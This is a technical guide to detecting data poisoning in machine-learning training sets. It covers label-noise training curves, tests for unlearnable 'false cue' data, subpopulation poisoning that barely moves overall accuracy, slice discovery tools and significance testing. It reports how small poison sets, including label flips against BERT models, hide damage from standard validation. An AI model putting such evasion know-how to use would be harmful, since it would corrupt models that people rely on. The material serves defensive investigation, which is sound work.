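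*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports when these phases occur in simple networks trained with 20% to 80% of their labels corrupted. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6. At epoch 5, with 40% of the labels corrupted, the network predicted the original, correct label for 95.7% of the corrupted examples. Training accuracy at that point was close to 1 − ρ, the share of labels that were still correct. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12 and was half complete by epochs 18 to 23. After 200 epochs, the networks had memorised 96% to 98% of the wrong labels.

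The training log can reveal wrong labels even when the final training accuracy does not. If a fraction ρ of the labels are wrong, training accuracy levels off near 1 − ρ, below validation accuracy, and then climbs again while validation accuracy falls. Subtracting the plateau accuracy from 1 gives a rough estimate of ρ. This works best when ρ is large, because with 5% wrong labels the plateau comes at about 95%, where training on clean data often slows down too.

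How far validation accuracy falls depends on how many labels are wrong and when training stops. In *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026), ResNet-18 approached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 at every level of label corruption, but its final clean test accuracy was lower when more labels were wrong. Many teams keep the version of the model with the best validation accuracy, which in this case comes from before most of the memorising happens. That version has a small gap and low training accuracy, so someone who looks only at its final scores may conclude that it needs longer training.

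Training for much longer can partly reverse the fall in validation accuracy. This is epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again. According to *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026), earlier experiments found the effect stronger with more label noise. In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), removing the label noise removed the dip in accuracy. *Forget Me Not* (2025) attributes the late recovery to correctly labelled examples that are hard to learn, which make up most of what the network fits late in training. Two models trained on identical data can therefore differ in validation accuracy if one stopped during the dip and the other after it. Before comparing two training runs, a team should check that they ran for the same number of epochs.

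Some tasks don't follow this order. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models learning arithmetic memorised wrong labels faster than correct ones and soon reached 100% training accuracy, while test accuracy improved much later. We can infer little about the data from a large gap early in such a run. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models trained on addition problems, some with wrong answers, first learned to add correctly, even on the mislabelled problems. They then memorised the wrong answers and still scored nearly 100% on clean validation problems, so there was almost no gap. The absence of a gap is therefore weak evidence that the labels are right.

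A false cue makes training accuracy rise faster. Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on several kinds of unlearnable examples and saw training accuracy rise rapidly to 100%, without the levelling-off that wrong labels cause. Test accuracy either failed to rise or rose a little and soon fell back. With Err-min(S), the best test accuracy across four learning rates was 40.8%, and an ordinary run ended at 10.09%. With Random(C), the early peak reached 79.3%. Ye and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a small linear classifier, which first moved towards the solution that clean data would give and then away from it.

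A simple check is to train with a low learning rate, so that the model's weights move only slightly at each step. At an initial rate of 0.0001, ResNet-18 could not finish learning clean CIFAR-10 in the time allowed, but it still reached 100% training accuracy on the altered versions. A team can choose a rate too low for its own model to fit an older, trusted snapshot of its data in the time allowed, then train on the new data at the same rate. If the model fits the new data quickly, they contain something much easier to learn.

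### Innocent causes and how to check them

Ordinary overfitting also makes validation accuracy rise and then fall, and several mundane mistakes can open a gap between training and validation accuracy without changing the training data. It makes sense to start by ruling out the causes that can be checked without retraining.

The simplest explanation for a drop in validation accuracy is that the validation set changed. Someone may have added harder items, corrected labels or refreshed the sample. The team can check this by scoring the previous model on the current validation set. If the old model now scores as badly as the new one, the change is in the evaluation. Comparing checksums of the validation files is quicker, but it only shows that something changed.

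Preprocessing may also differ between the two sets. For example, the training code may scale pixel values to between 0 and 1 while the evaluation code leaves them between 0 and 255. To check, the team passes a few hundred training records through the validation pipeline and scores the finished model on them. If accuracy on those records drops to about the level of validation accuracy, the pipeline is probably the cause. However, poisoned records may also fail this check, because resizing, compressing or converting a picture to greyscale can destroy a false cue. Preprocessing the validation data in the same way as the training data should distinguish the two causes, since the gap will close if preprocessing caused it but remain if the validation data lack the cue.

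A related error is to compare accuracies measured in different ways. Training software often reports training accuracy as an average over an epoch, during which the model is still changing and its inputs are randomly distorted. Both accuracies should come from running the finished model on undistorted inputs.

Duplicates can create an apparent gap in two ways. Copies within the training set raise training accuracy because each memorised record counts several times, and counting each record once corrects this. Copies shared between the training and validation data raise validation accuracy, which hides a gap until someone removes them. Suppose 35% of the validation items have copies in the training set, roughly the rate in the scanned-document benchmark described earlier, and the model gets all of those items right and 90% of the others. It scores 93.5% before the copies are removed and 90%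 after. Scoring the copied and uncopied items separately shows whether accuracy on the uncopied items has changed.

If the gap remains after these checks, the most informative experiment is to retrain the model on the previous snapshot of the training data, with the current code and settings. For example, the spam filter's accuracy on January's emails fell from 94% to 88% after retraining. If the current code and the old data give 94% again, something in the new data is responsible. If they give 88%, the team should look at the code, the settings and the software libraries. The team should train each version with several random seeds, since one run may be unlucky.

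Overfitting can be severe even on clean data. One network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with its original labels had 100% training accuracy and 52.39% test accuracy. The size of a gap is therefore poor evidence of poisoning unless the team knows how large the gap was before.

Varying the regularisation, meaning the settings that make memorising harder, helps separate overfitting from wrong labels. Arpit and colleagues trained networks on real CIFAR-10 and on a version with random labels, using several regularisers at many strengths. The most effective was dropout, a common method that switches off random parts of the network during training. It greatly reduced how well the networks fitted random labels, with little loss of validation accuracy on real data. A team can therefore raise dropout in steps. If training accuracy falls by ten points and levels off while validation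 accuracy holds or improves, perhaps a tenth of the records don't fit the general pattern. Some of these could be unusual records with correct labels, so people need to look at a sample. The choice of regulariser also matters. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, stopped one of Zhang and colleagues' networks from fitting random labels, but others still fitted them.

The team can also refit the model on a quarter, a half and all of the training data. If the model is overfitting, more data of the same kind normally improves it, so the gap narrows. If it relies on a false cue, the gap stays wide because the added records contain the cue too. The gap can also narrow when labels are wrong, but training time can help distinguish this case from overfitting. In Arpit and colleagues' runs, the time needed to fit all the training data grew far more steeply with dataset size when the data contained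 noise.

None of these refits separates poisoning from honest labelling errors, which can produce as clear a curve as an attack. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared human annotators' errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with artificial errors at the same rate. The networks fitted the human errors more easily because those errors, like Allegro's, followed a pattern. People tend to mislabel ambiguous or misleading pictures.

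The blind relabelling described earlier can help, done on random samples from both the old and the new snapshot. If the error rates are about the same, labelling errors don't explain why the gap has grown. If the new rate is higher, the type of error matters. Tired annotators tend to mislabel blurred or borderline items, so a run of wrong labels on obvious items suggests another cause. That cause could still be innocent, such as two swapped columns in a spreadsheet, and an attacker could choose borderline items on purpose.

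### Two tests for a false cue

Zhu and colleagues used the simplicity of false cues to design two tests that need no clean data. Both assess a dataset as a whole and don't identify individual records.

The first test asks whether the training data are too easy. The investigator:

1. takes the suspect dataset with its labels, and uses no data augmentation, which is the practice of randomly cropping, flipping or recolouring images during training;
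2. trains a linear model on it, or a network with two layers whose hidden layer is as wide as the input;
3. measures accuracy on the same data, and flags the dataset if the result is above 70%.

A linear model reaches 46.53% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues altered all 50,000 training images with the Random(C) method, then built a linear classifier directly from the ten patterns they had added, with no training. It classified 49,963 of the altered images correctly. They also prove that data altered this way are very likely to be linearly separable if the images are large enough. For 50,000 images in ten classes, with alterations of the usual strength, their formula gives a guarantee only above roughly 250,000 input values, which is a colour image about 290 pixels square. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so the guarantee doesn't cover them and the evidence that they become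 separable is experimental.

The second test destroys the natural content of the images and checks whether anything predictive is left. The investigator:

1. splits the suspect dataset at random into a training part and a held-out part;
2. adds a large constant to every pixel of the training part, either +0.5 or −0.5 when pixels run from 0 to 1;
3. trains an ordinary deep network on the shifted images, again without augmentation;
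4. scores it on the unshifted held-out part, and flags the dataset if accuracy is above 70%.

The constant is about 16 times the largest change that most of these attacks allow. A network can't apply much of what it learns about frogs from the shifted images to normal ones, but the shift doesn't remove the cue, because adding the same number everywhere leaves its pattern intact. The results below are for CIFAR-10, both unaltered and altered by five methods.

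| Dataset | Linear model | Two-layer network | Constant of +0.5 | Constant of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 46.53% | 57.33% | 42.12% | 49.08% |
| Random(C) | 100.0% | 99.13% | 99.84% | 100.0% |
| Err-min(S) | 99.99% | 99.77% | 100.0% | 97.85% |
| AR | 46.96% | 96.75% | 99.98% | 90.96% |
| CP | 47.49% | 56.87% | 78.28% | 81.31% |
| CUDA | 97.89% | 80.40% | 25.08% | 13.62% |

AR passes the linear test, CP passes with both simple models, and CUDA passes the constant-shift test. Every method in the table fails at least one test, so an investigator should run both tests.

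Augmentation can hide poisoning from the first test. Without strong augmentation, a two-layer network fitted 99.41% of a version of CIFAR-10 altered by a method called RobustEM. With the strong augmentation that some training methods use, it fitted only 27.27%, close to the 27.41% it fitted of clean CIFAR-10 under the same augmentation. Even with ordinary crops and flips, a linear model can miss the signal. Investigators should therefore test the raw files rather than the output of the training pipeline.

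Augmentation that hides the cue from the test can also keep the network from relying on it, so a recovery in accuracy under augmentation can help confirm poisoning. Strong augmentation raised Zhu and colleagues' clean test accuracy from 10.09% to 75.62% for Err-min(S). Liu and colleagues found that adding greyscale conversion raised a network's accuracy from 24.82% to 89.15% when it was trained on data altered by the error-minimising method, about what clean data gave with the same treatment. Overfitting can't easily explain a recovery that large. Liu and colleagues' own alterations withstood most of the augmentations they tried, so a failure to recover doesn't rule out poisoning.

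With the constant of −0.5, the five methods that Zhu and colleagues tested scored above 70% when 60% or more of the images were altered, and most scored below 70% when 40% were. The share of altered data matters less than these scores suggest, because a dataset with so many clean images generally trains a reasonable classifier and so would not produce the collapse that prompted the test.

False alarms are a more serious problem. The 70% threshold gave none in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, but those included only three clean datasets, all hard for simple models. Khan and Abusaqer's logistic regression scored 90.05% on clean MNIST test images and 82.95% on clean Fashion-MNIST, and training accuracy is rarely lower than test accuracy, so the first test would almost certainly flag both datasets. It would probably flag a spam filter's data too, since a linear model can often recognise spam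 from word counts. Even on clean CIFAR-10 images, Yu and colleagues' two-layer network narrowly exceeded the threshold, reaching 70.1% compared with 57.33% for Zhu and colleagues'.

Small datasets also raise false alarms, because a linear model with more weights per class than there are examples can fit almost any set of labels. A set of 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images would fail the first test, since each image has 3,072 values and the model has a weight per class for each one.

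Replacing the fixed threshold with a comparison solves both problems. The team runs the same test, with the same settings, on an equally large sample of trusted older data from the same task, and checks whether the model fits the new data much better. If a linear model fits 48% of last year's images and 97% of this year's, the new images contain a simple cue. The cue may have an innocent source, such as a supplier who photographs each class with a different camera.

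Neither test can detect flipped labels. Random flips make a dataset harder for a simple model, which lowers the model's score and moves it away from the threshold.

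## Finding the subset on which the model got worse

The two tests for a false cue work only when most of a dataset's records contain the cue. Subpopulation poisoning needs far fewer records and barely changes the overall score, so the investigator must first find the group on which accuracy fell.

### Target damage and collateral damage

Jagielski and colleagues describe the attacked group with a filter function F, which equals 1 for inputs in the group and 0 for all others. The group can be any set of inputs that lie close together on some measure of distance, such as people with the same education, race and gender, or images that a neural network represents in similar ways. Let f be the model that a training method produces from the clean data, and g the model that the same method produces from the same data plus the poison. For a natural input x with right label y,

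target damage = P(g(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1) − P(f(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1)

collateral damage = P(g(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0) − P(f(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0)

Both formulas subtract the clean model's error, because a group can be hard to classify even without poisoning. If f misclassifies 30% of the group and g misclassifies 80%, the target damage is 50 points.

Unlike a backdoor, this failure needs no trigger. The model makes errors on unaltered members of the group, including ones the attacker never saw. Jagielski and colleagues therefore measured both kinds of damage on unmodified, held-out test data. A trusted set with enough members of the group will show the drop if the team scores the group separately.

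In one experiment they trained a large image network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Adding 126 poisoned images, about 0.5% of the total, produced a 74% error rate on one group, while accuracy elsewhere stayed close to the clean model's. Their results table lists nearly the same number, 73.8 points, as the target damage, which is the increase in error over the clean model. Both figures can be right only if the clean model made almost no mistakes on that group. They also trained a gender classifier on face photographs from UTKFace, where adding 29 photographs to a training set of 7,000 raised the error on one group by 50 points.

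The table below gives the target damage, in percentage points, when the attacker adds one poisoned record for each clean record in the group. UCI Adult contains census records, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. IMDB contains film reviews, which the model classifies as positive or negative.

| Data | Basis of the groups | Worst group | Average of worst five | Average of worst ten |
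|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | Education, race and gender | 46.7 | 21.0 | 14.8 |
| UCI Adult | Clusters | 37.5 | 34.3 | 24.0 |
| UTKFace, large network | Clusters | 50.0 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| CIFAR-10, large network | Clusters | 73.8 | 61.6 | 51.8 |
| IMDB, large network | Clusters | 20.4 | 12.9 | 8.0 |

These are the worst groups that Jagielski and colleagues found, not typical ones. On UCI Adult with recorded attributes, one group lost 46.7 points and the next nine averaged about 11. Each group had between 10 and 100 records, so a few test items can change the result a lot, and the worst result among many small groups is partly due to chance. More poison did not always do more damage. When the researchers doubled the amount, the worst group's loss fell to 25.0 points, which they attribute to the unpredictability of neural network training.

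### How overall accuracy hides the drop

If the attacked group makes up a share s of the evaluation data, then

fall in overall accuracy = s × target damage + (1 − s) × collateral damage

If accuracy falls by 50 points on a subset that makes up 1% of the validation data, and nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by half a point. That is five extra errors on a validation set of 1,000 items, and it would rarely stop a release. *(A)iSpy* (2026) says that this kind of attack leaves global accuracy unaffected, which lets the model pass standard validation checks, though "unaffected" is slightly too strong.

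Collateral damage can lower overall accuracy more than the damage to the attacked group does. For the large CIFAR-10 network, collateral damage averaged 1.3 points over the five hardest-hit groups. If a group with 0.5% of the test images loses 74 points and everything else loses 1.3, overall accuracy falls by about 1.7 points, of which the attacked group accounts for only 0.4. A team that looks through a random sample of the new errors will therefore mostly see images from outside the group.

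Scoring by class helps, but averaging over a whole class can still hide the drop. If the attacked group makes up 5% of its class, a 74-point loss on that group lowers the class's accuracy by 3.7 points. The drop is large only in a subset that is mostly attacked inputs.

### Searching for the subset

Jagielski and colleagues prove that no purely automatic defence can protect certain kinds of model from these attacks. These models treat each group separately, roughly by adopting its most common label. If false records outnumber true ones in a group, the model adopts the false label, and nothing in the data shows which label was right. They suggest that a diverse, carefully annotated validation set might avoid the problem, because people supply the right labels. But its builders need to know which groups an attacker might choose, and an investigator usually doesn't know this and has to search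 for the affected group.

The best first step is to score the current and previous models on the same trusted items and mark every item that the previous model got right and the current one gets wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 validation emails, accuracy on the 50 invoices fell from 94% to 40%. Suppose 28 invoices went from right to wrong and one went from wrong to right. Among the other 950 emails, 15 flipped each way, as often happens in retraining for no particular reason. Invoices are 5% of the emails and 34% of the current model's errors, but 65% of its new errors, so the group is much easier to see when looking only at new errors.

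Next, the investigator breaks the results down by recorded attributes, such as class, region, language, date, device and input source, and by combinations of them. The breakdown should include personal attributes such as race and age, even if the model never receives them as inputs. The networks trained on UTKFace received only pixels as input, yet poisoning lowered accuracy on one group defined by race and age from 100% to 60%. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) presents an attack designed to reduce fairness between groups while having little effect on overall accuracy.

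The number of groups grows quickly as attributes are combined. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, formed 4,338 groups from the UCI Adult dataset using at most three attributes at a time. With that many groups, accuracy will drop sharply on some by chance, so ranking the groups by the size of the drop gives the investigator only leads to follow up.

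Accuracy also tends to drop together on groups that overlap. Suppose it has fallen by 5 points on emails from Germany, 6 points on emails with attachments and 54 points on invoices. The investigator can remove the invoices and rescore the other two groups. If both return to their old accuracy, the invoices explain all three drops. If German emails are still 4 points down, something else is also lowering accuracy on them. Similarly, *HiBug2* (2025), which presents a tool for debugging image models, reports that fixing one weak subset may improve related ones.

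Comparing the confusion matrices of the previous and current models can also help find the subset, and it requires no attributes beyond the labels. A confusion matrix counts how often a model gives each answer for each true class. Jagielski and colleagues' attacks used a single wrong label for the whole group, so the new errors should collect in one cell. Suppose the trusted set has 1,000 pictures of cars, 50 of them green, and the current model labels 37 of the green ones as birds. Accuracy on cars falls by only 3.7 points, but if the previous model mistook two cars for birds, the count in that cell rises from 2 to 39, which is easy to notice. Looking at the 39 pictures would then show that most are green. The method is less useful for a spam filter, which has only two possible answers and therefore only two kinds of error.

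When the data have no useful attributes, the investigator can form groups by clustering. The investigator runs each trusted item through a network, takes the numbers one of its inner layers produces, and groups items with similar numbers. The network should be one the investigator trusts, such as the version from before the suspect data arrived. The investigator then scores both models on each cluster.

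Jagielski and colleagues compared clusters from different layers of a small CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy on the five worst-affected clusters fell by an average of 18.7 points when the clusters were based on raw pixels, and by 32.7 when they were based on the last layer. They wanted to choose groups to attack, but the result also helps a defender, because it suggests that networks treat images with similar late-layer representations as a unit. Clusters of such images are more likely to coincide with a drop than groups of images that only share colours. Using anywhere from 50 to 400 clusters made little difference, although at 400 some clusters contained no test images. With 10,000 test images, 100 clusters leave about 100 images in each.

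### Automatic slice discovery

Several programs automate this search. Researchers call the subsets slices and the task slice discovery. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a program that works in three steps:

1. It turns each validation item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, using a network such as CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text.
2. It sorts the items into slices whose members have similar embeddings, the same true label and the same prediction from the model under test.
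3. It compares each slice with a long list of phrases and returns the phrase that fits best.

For the sorting step, Domino assumes that each item belongs to one slice and fits the slices by maximising

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

where Sⱼ is a slice, zᵢ is the embedding of item i, yᵢ is its true label and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction. If γ were 0, this would be ordinary clustering by embedding. A larger γ favours slices whose members share an error, such as legitimate invoices that the filter calls spam.

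Domino looks for subsets on which a model performs poorly, whether or not the previous model did better on them. An investigator could adapt it to look for changes by replacing the true labels with the previous model's predictions, so that each slice collects items on which the two models disagree in the same way. Eyuboglu and colleagues did not test this variation.

They tested the original on 1,235 problems built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with at least one known weak subset. Some subsets were rare in training, some lacked a cue that the model had learned to rely on, and some had more wrong labels than the rest of the data. The mislabelled subsets are the most similar to subpopulation poisoning, but at most 30% of their labels were wrong. Adding one poisoned record for each clean one makes half of a group's labels wrong, which should leave a stronger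 signal.

Domino found 36% of the subsets, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It did better on rare and mislabelled subsets of photographs. On average, 64% of the ten items it ranked highest in the best-matching slice belonged to the known subset, about twice the share for the next-best method. For subsets that lacked a cue, sorting the items into the cells of the confusion matrix worked better than Domino, which is a good reason to read the confusion matrix before installing anything.

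The choice of embedding also mattered. On photographs, embeddings from the model under test gave precision nearly 15 points lower than those from either of two general-purpose networks. On medical images, they did worst on the rare and mislabelled subsets. These results support using a separate network for the clustering described above, particularly since poisoned labels may have changed how the suspect model represents the group.

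On the same kind of test, *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports higher precision for its method than for Domino and two others on all three kinds of subset, across 886 public test problems.

But these scores leave out much of what an investigator needs to know. *CB-SLICE* (2026) describes a common calculation, which takes the slice that best matches each known subset and counts how many of the slice's top ten items belong to that subset. A program that returned one good slice and 19 meaningless ones would get full marks. The score also doesn't show how much of the weak subset the slice covers. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that earlier work mostly reports precision because measures of coverage depend on how one matches slices to subsets. Outside a benchmark, an investigator has no list of known subsets to check against, a problem that *HiBug2* also raises.

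People then have to work out what the items in a slice have in common, and they often get it wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 40 slices from Domino and a similar program, PlaneSpot, to 15 people. The participants wrote 180 hypotheses about where an object-detection model did badly. To test each hypothesis, the researchers measured the model's accuracy on up to 40 other pictures that fitted it. Slices from the two programs led to correct hypotheses more often than random collections of errors did. But participants often described the same slice differently, and a description that fitted more of the pictures in a slice was no more likely to be correct.

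An investigator should copy that last check. If the newly misclassified emails look like invoices from German suppliers, the next step is to collect fresh invoices of that kind, including ones the model might get right, and score both models on them. The original slice can't show whether the model got worse on such invoices in general, because the program chose the emails in it partly because the model misclassified them.

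A search that finds nothing isn't strong evidence that every subset is fine. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs can give a false sense of security and advise teams to keep running ordinary evaluations on accurately labelled, representative data.

### Which subsets are easiest to poison

Rose and colleagues asked whether some groups are easier to poison than others. For each group in the UCI Adult dataset, they counted how many poisoned records it took to make a linear support vector machine misclassify half of the group, then divided that number by the size of the clean training set. This ratio did not correlate strongly with the group's size, or with the clean model's accuracy or loss (a measure of how wrong the model's scores are) on the group.

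A property they call the model loss difference did correlate. Among the models that get at least half of the group wrong, one fits the clean training data as a whole best. The loss difference is how much worse that model fits those data than the clean model does. When the difference is small, a model can change its answers for the group while barely changing the others, so the clean records do little to prevent the change. When the group sits among similar records with the same label, those records keep the model from changing its answers for the group.

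*Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, the researchers' interactive article, shows this with two-dimensional data. Groups at the edge of a cluster are easy to poison, while poisoning one in the middle took over 800 points. In the census data, the clean model classified two groups perfectly: low earners who had never married, and low earners who were divorced and worked in craft or repair jobs. Poisoning the first group took 1,490 records, and poisoning the second took 281. High accuracy on a group before an attack is therefore a poor predictor of how well the group would withstand one.

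Simple descriptions don't predict vulnerability well either. Among groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, poisoning was easier when more people with the same attributes had the opposite label, but groups that were alike in this respect still varied widely. Attacking female clerical workers whom the census listed as "unmarried" required poison equal to 2% of the training set, against 7% for those listed as "not in family". An investigator couldn't have guessed that from the names of the groups, so it makes sense to score all of them instead of a shortlist that looks vulnerable. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) makes a similar point about attacks on single inputs, where average success rates hide how much the difficulty varies between targets.

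Rose and colleagues used only linear models. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on models of different sizes, flipping the labels of existing records. They used UCI Adult, CivilComments (online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities). At their higher standard setting, two thirds of each group's labels were wrong. The largest model then suffered 89% more target damage than the smallest on UCI Adult, 45% more on CivilComments and 22% more on CelebA.

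Large models often start with higher accuracy, but this doesn't fully explain why poisoning lowers their accuracy more. After poisoning, the largest of the four language models that Gupta and colleagues tested on CivilComments was less accurate than the smallest on 21 of 32 groups. Their explanation is that a large model can memorise what is peculiar to one group, including its false labels, without changing its answers for similar inputs. A small model has to use broader rules, and correct labels in neighbouring groups limit how much the false labels change those rules.

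Model size had the greatest effect on medium-sized groups, such as one of 314 non-toxic comments that mentioned Buddhists. Poisoning lowered the accuracy of BERT Tiny, the smallest language model, by 2 points on this group, and that of the larger BERT Medium by 82 points. On the largest groups, accuracy fell by about the same amount for all the models. On the smallest groups, accuracy fell by an average of only 4 points in CivilComments and 9 in CelebA, even with heavy poisoning.

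Gupta and colleagues conclude that attacks on small annotated groups are infeasible. That may be true of the kinds of groups they studied, but the 29 photographs that lowered accuracy on a UTKFace group by 50 points targeted a small cluster. The network already represented those faces as similar, whereas an annotation such as hair colour may not correspond to any grouping in the network's representations. A team should therefore include small clusters in its search.

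Gupta and colleagues found that poisoning generally did more damage to larger groups, while Rose and colleagues found no clear link with size. But the studies measured different things. Rose and colleagues measured how much poison, as a share of the whole training set, was needed to reach a fixed level of damage. Gupta and colleagues fixed the poison as a share of the group, so a group ten times larger received ten times as many false labels.

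If a large model's accuracy has collapsed on a subset, the team can also train a much smaller model on the same data, which takes relatively little compute. The drop in each model should be measured against a clean model of the same size, because small models are often worse on unusual inputs anyway. A drop of 80 points in the large model and 2 in the small one would fit the pattern of false labels confined to that subset. The experiment can't distinguish malicious labels from mistaken ones, and accuracy on a large subset may collapse in both models.

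### Weak subsets in clean models

Someone who scores a model on hundreds of subsets will find some with low accuracy even if nobody has attacked it. In 1,602 of Rose and colleagues' 4,338 census groups, or 37%, the clean model already misclassified at least half of the members. Everyone in these 1,602 groups earned $50,000 or less, and many probably came from broader groups in which most people earned more. The researchers left the 1,602 groups out of their analysis because the model already failed on them without an attack.

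Eyuboglu and colleagues describe how models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays often rely on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment. They then miss collapsed lungs in patients who have no drain yet, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. The model would fail on this subset even if every label in the training data were right.

A low score is therefore weak evidence of poisoning. A drop relative to a comparable clean model is stronger evidence, which is why both damage formulas subtract the clean model's error. Suppose a model's accuracy is 45% on handwritten notes and 71% on invoices, while a clean model scores 46% on the notes and 94% on the invoices. The invoices are the subset to investigate for poisoning, because accuracy on them is 23 points lower than the clean model's. The notes also need attention, but for other reasons, since the clean model scores about the same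 on them.

To be comparable, the clean model should have the same architecture, code and settings as the suspect model, and the team should score both on the same items. The previous production version is a convenient substitute, but it may differ in all of these respects. The model from the retraining experiment described earlier, which was trained with the current code on the older snapshot of the data, is a better choice. It still isn't exactly the f in the formulas, because the newer snapshot also contains honest records that the older one lacks.

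Sometimes no clean model exists, because the data may have been poisoned from the start. The investigator can then compare the model's accuracy on the group with its accuracy on others of similar size and difficulty. If the filter gets 93% of receipts and 92% of purchase orders right but only 40% of invoices, the investigator has reason to relabel a sample of the invoices in the training data. This evidence is much weaker than a comparison with a clean model, since invoices might be harder than they look.

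Even a clear drop in accuracy relative to a clean model can have an innocent cause. A new contractor may have misread the instructions for one category, or a supplier may have withdrawn and taken most of the examples of a rare group with it. The team's own filters can also cause a drop. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that screening for poisoned records can disproportionately remove legitimate ones from an unusual group. The next model then has fewer examples of that group, and its accuracy there may fall. Before blaming an attacker, the team should check how many of the group's records its filters removed.

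## Testing whether a subset's drop is more than chance

Chance can also lower accuracy on a subset. The evaluation items are a sample, and a different sample would give a different score. Training is partly random too, so two models trained on the same data can differ, sometimes much more on one subset than overall. An investigator can check for both kinds of chance in four steps:

1. Score the previous and current models on the same trusted items, and run McNemar's test on each subset.
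2. Make the threshold stricter to allow for the number of subsets examined.
3. Test any subset that still stands out on freshly collected and labelled items.
4. Retrain with several random seeds, and check that the drop is larger than the usual difference between runs.

### The standard error of an accuracy

The standard error is the typical distance between the accuracy on a sample and the accuracy on all inputs of the same kind. For n independent items and an accuracy of p, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives

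SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the difference between two independent samples, the standard error is √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

Suppose a model gets 90% of 10,000 items right, with a standard error of 0.3 points, and the next model gets 89.5% right on a different 10,000. The half-point drop is about 1.2 standard errors of the difference, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. This probability is the p-value, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. A fall from 90% to 40% between two samples of 100 items is about 8.7 standard errors, far more than sampling would plausibly produce.

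The usual 95% interval, p ± 1.96 SE, works poorly on small subsets. For the spam filter that got 47 of 50 invoices right, it runs from 87.4% to 100.6%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with known true accuracies and found that at 100 items these intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which with z = 1.96 is

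(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval is 83.8% to 97.9% for 47 invoices out of 50, and 27.6% to 53.8% for 20 out of 50. Miller recommends the simpler interval for evaluations with many questions, where the choice makes little difference. Most subsets are small, so the Wilson interval is the better default here.

### McNemar's test on the items where the models disagree

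When both models score the same items, the items that both get right or both get wrong reveal nothing about which model is better. McNemar's test uses only the others. Let b be the number of items that went from right to wrong, and c the number that went from wrong to right. If the models are equally accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value is then

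p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed over k from 0 to the smaller of b and c

where C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from b + c. If b and c are equal, p is 1.

Suppose 12 items in a subset are newly wrong and 3 are newly right. The chance of 3 or fewer heads in 15 tosses is 576/32,768, or 0.0176, so the two-sided p-value is 0.035. For the invoices described earlier, with 28 newly wrong and 1 newly right, the two-sided p-value is about one in nine million.

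Testing both models on the same items can make a comparison much more sensitive. Suppose the earlier half-point drop came from testing both models on the same 10,000 items, with 150 newly wrong and 100 newly right. The drop is then (150 − 100)/√250, or 3.2 standard errors, instead of 1.2. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends McNemar's test over a test of the difference between two proportions, citing a 1998 comparison by Dietterich.

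The exact test raises fewer false alarms than its threshold allows. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false-alarm rates of several versions of the test at the 5% threshold, across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact version's rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5%, and it detected real differences more often than the exact version. In the example of 12 and 3, it gives 0.021. They studied only the 5% threshold, so the exact test is safer at the much stricter thresholds needed after a search.

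All these calculations assume that the items are independent. If the 12 newly wrong invoices share one supplier's template, they are closer to one observation than to 12. Miller shows that allowing for such grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses several rewordings of each question and keeps them together when resampling. An investigator can resample whole suppliers in the same way, or keep one invoice from each.

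That paper also runs a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. The test is useful for language models whose answers vary between runs. If comparing the previous model with itself flags many subsets, the procedure is at fault.

### Allowing for the number of subsets examined

Testing 200 subsets at a threshold of 0.05 can produce up to ten false alarms on average, even if accuracy hasn't changed on any of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. For 200 subsets, the threshold becomes 0.05/200 = 0.00025. The result with 12 newly wrong and 3 newly right has a p-value of 0.035, which is far too high to pass. With 3 newly right, at least 22 would have to be newly wrong. The drop on invoices is still significant, with a p-value well below the corrected threshold.

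The count must include every subset the investigator looked at, even those that seemed uninteresting. For the 4,338 census groups that Rose and colleagues formed, the threshold would be about 0.00001.

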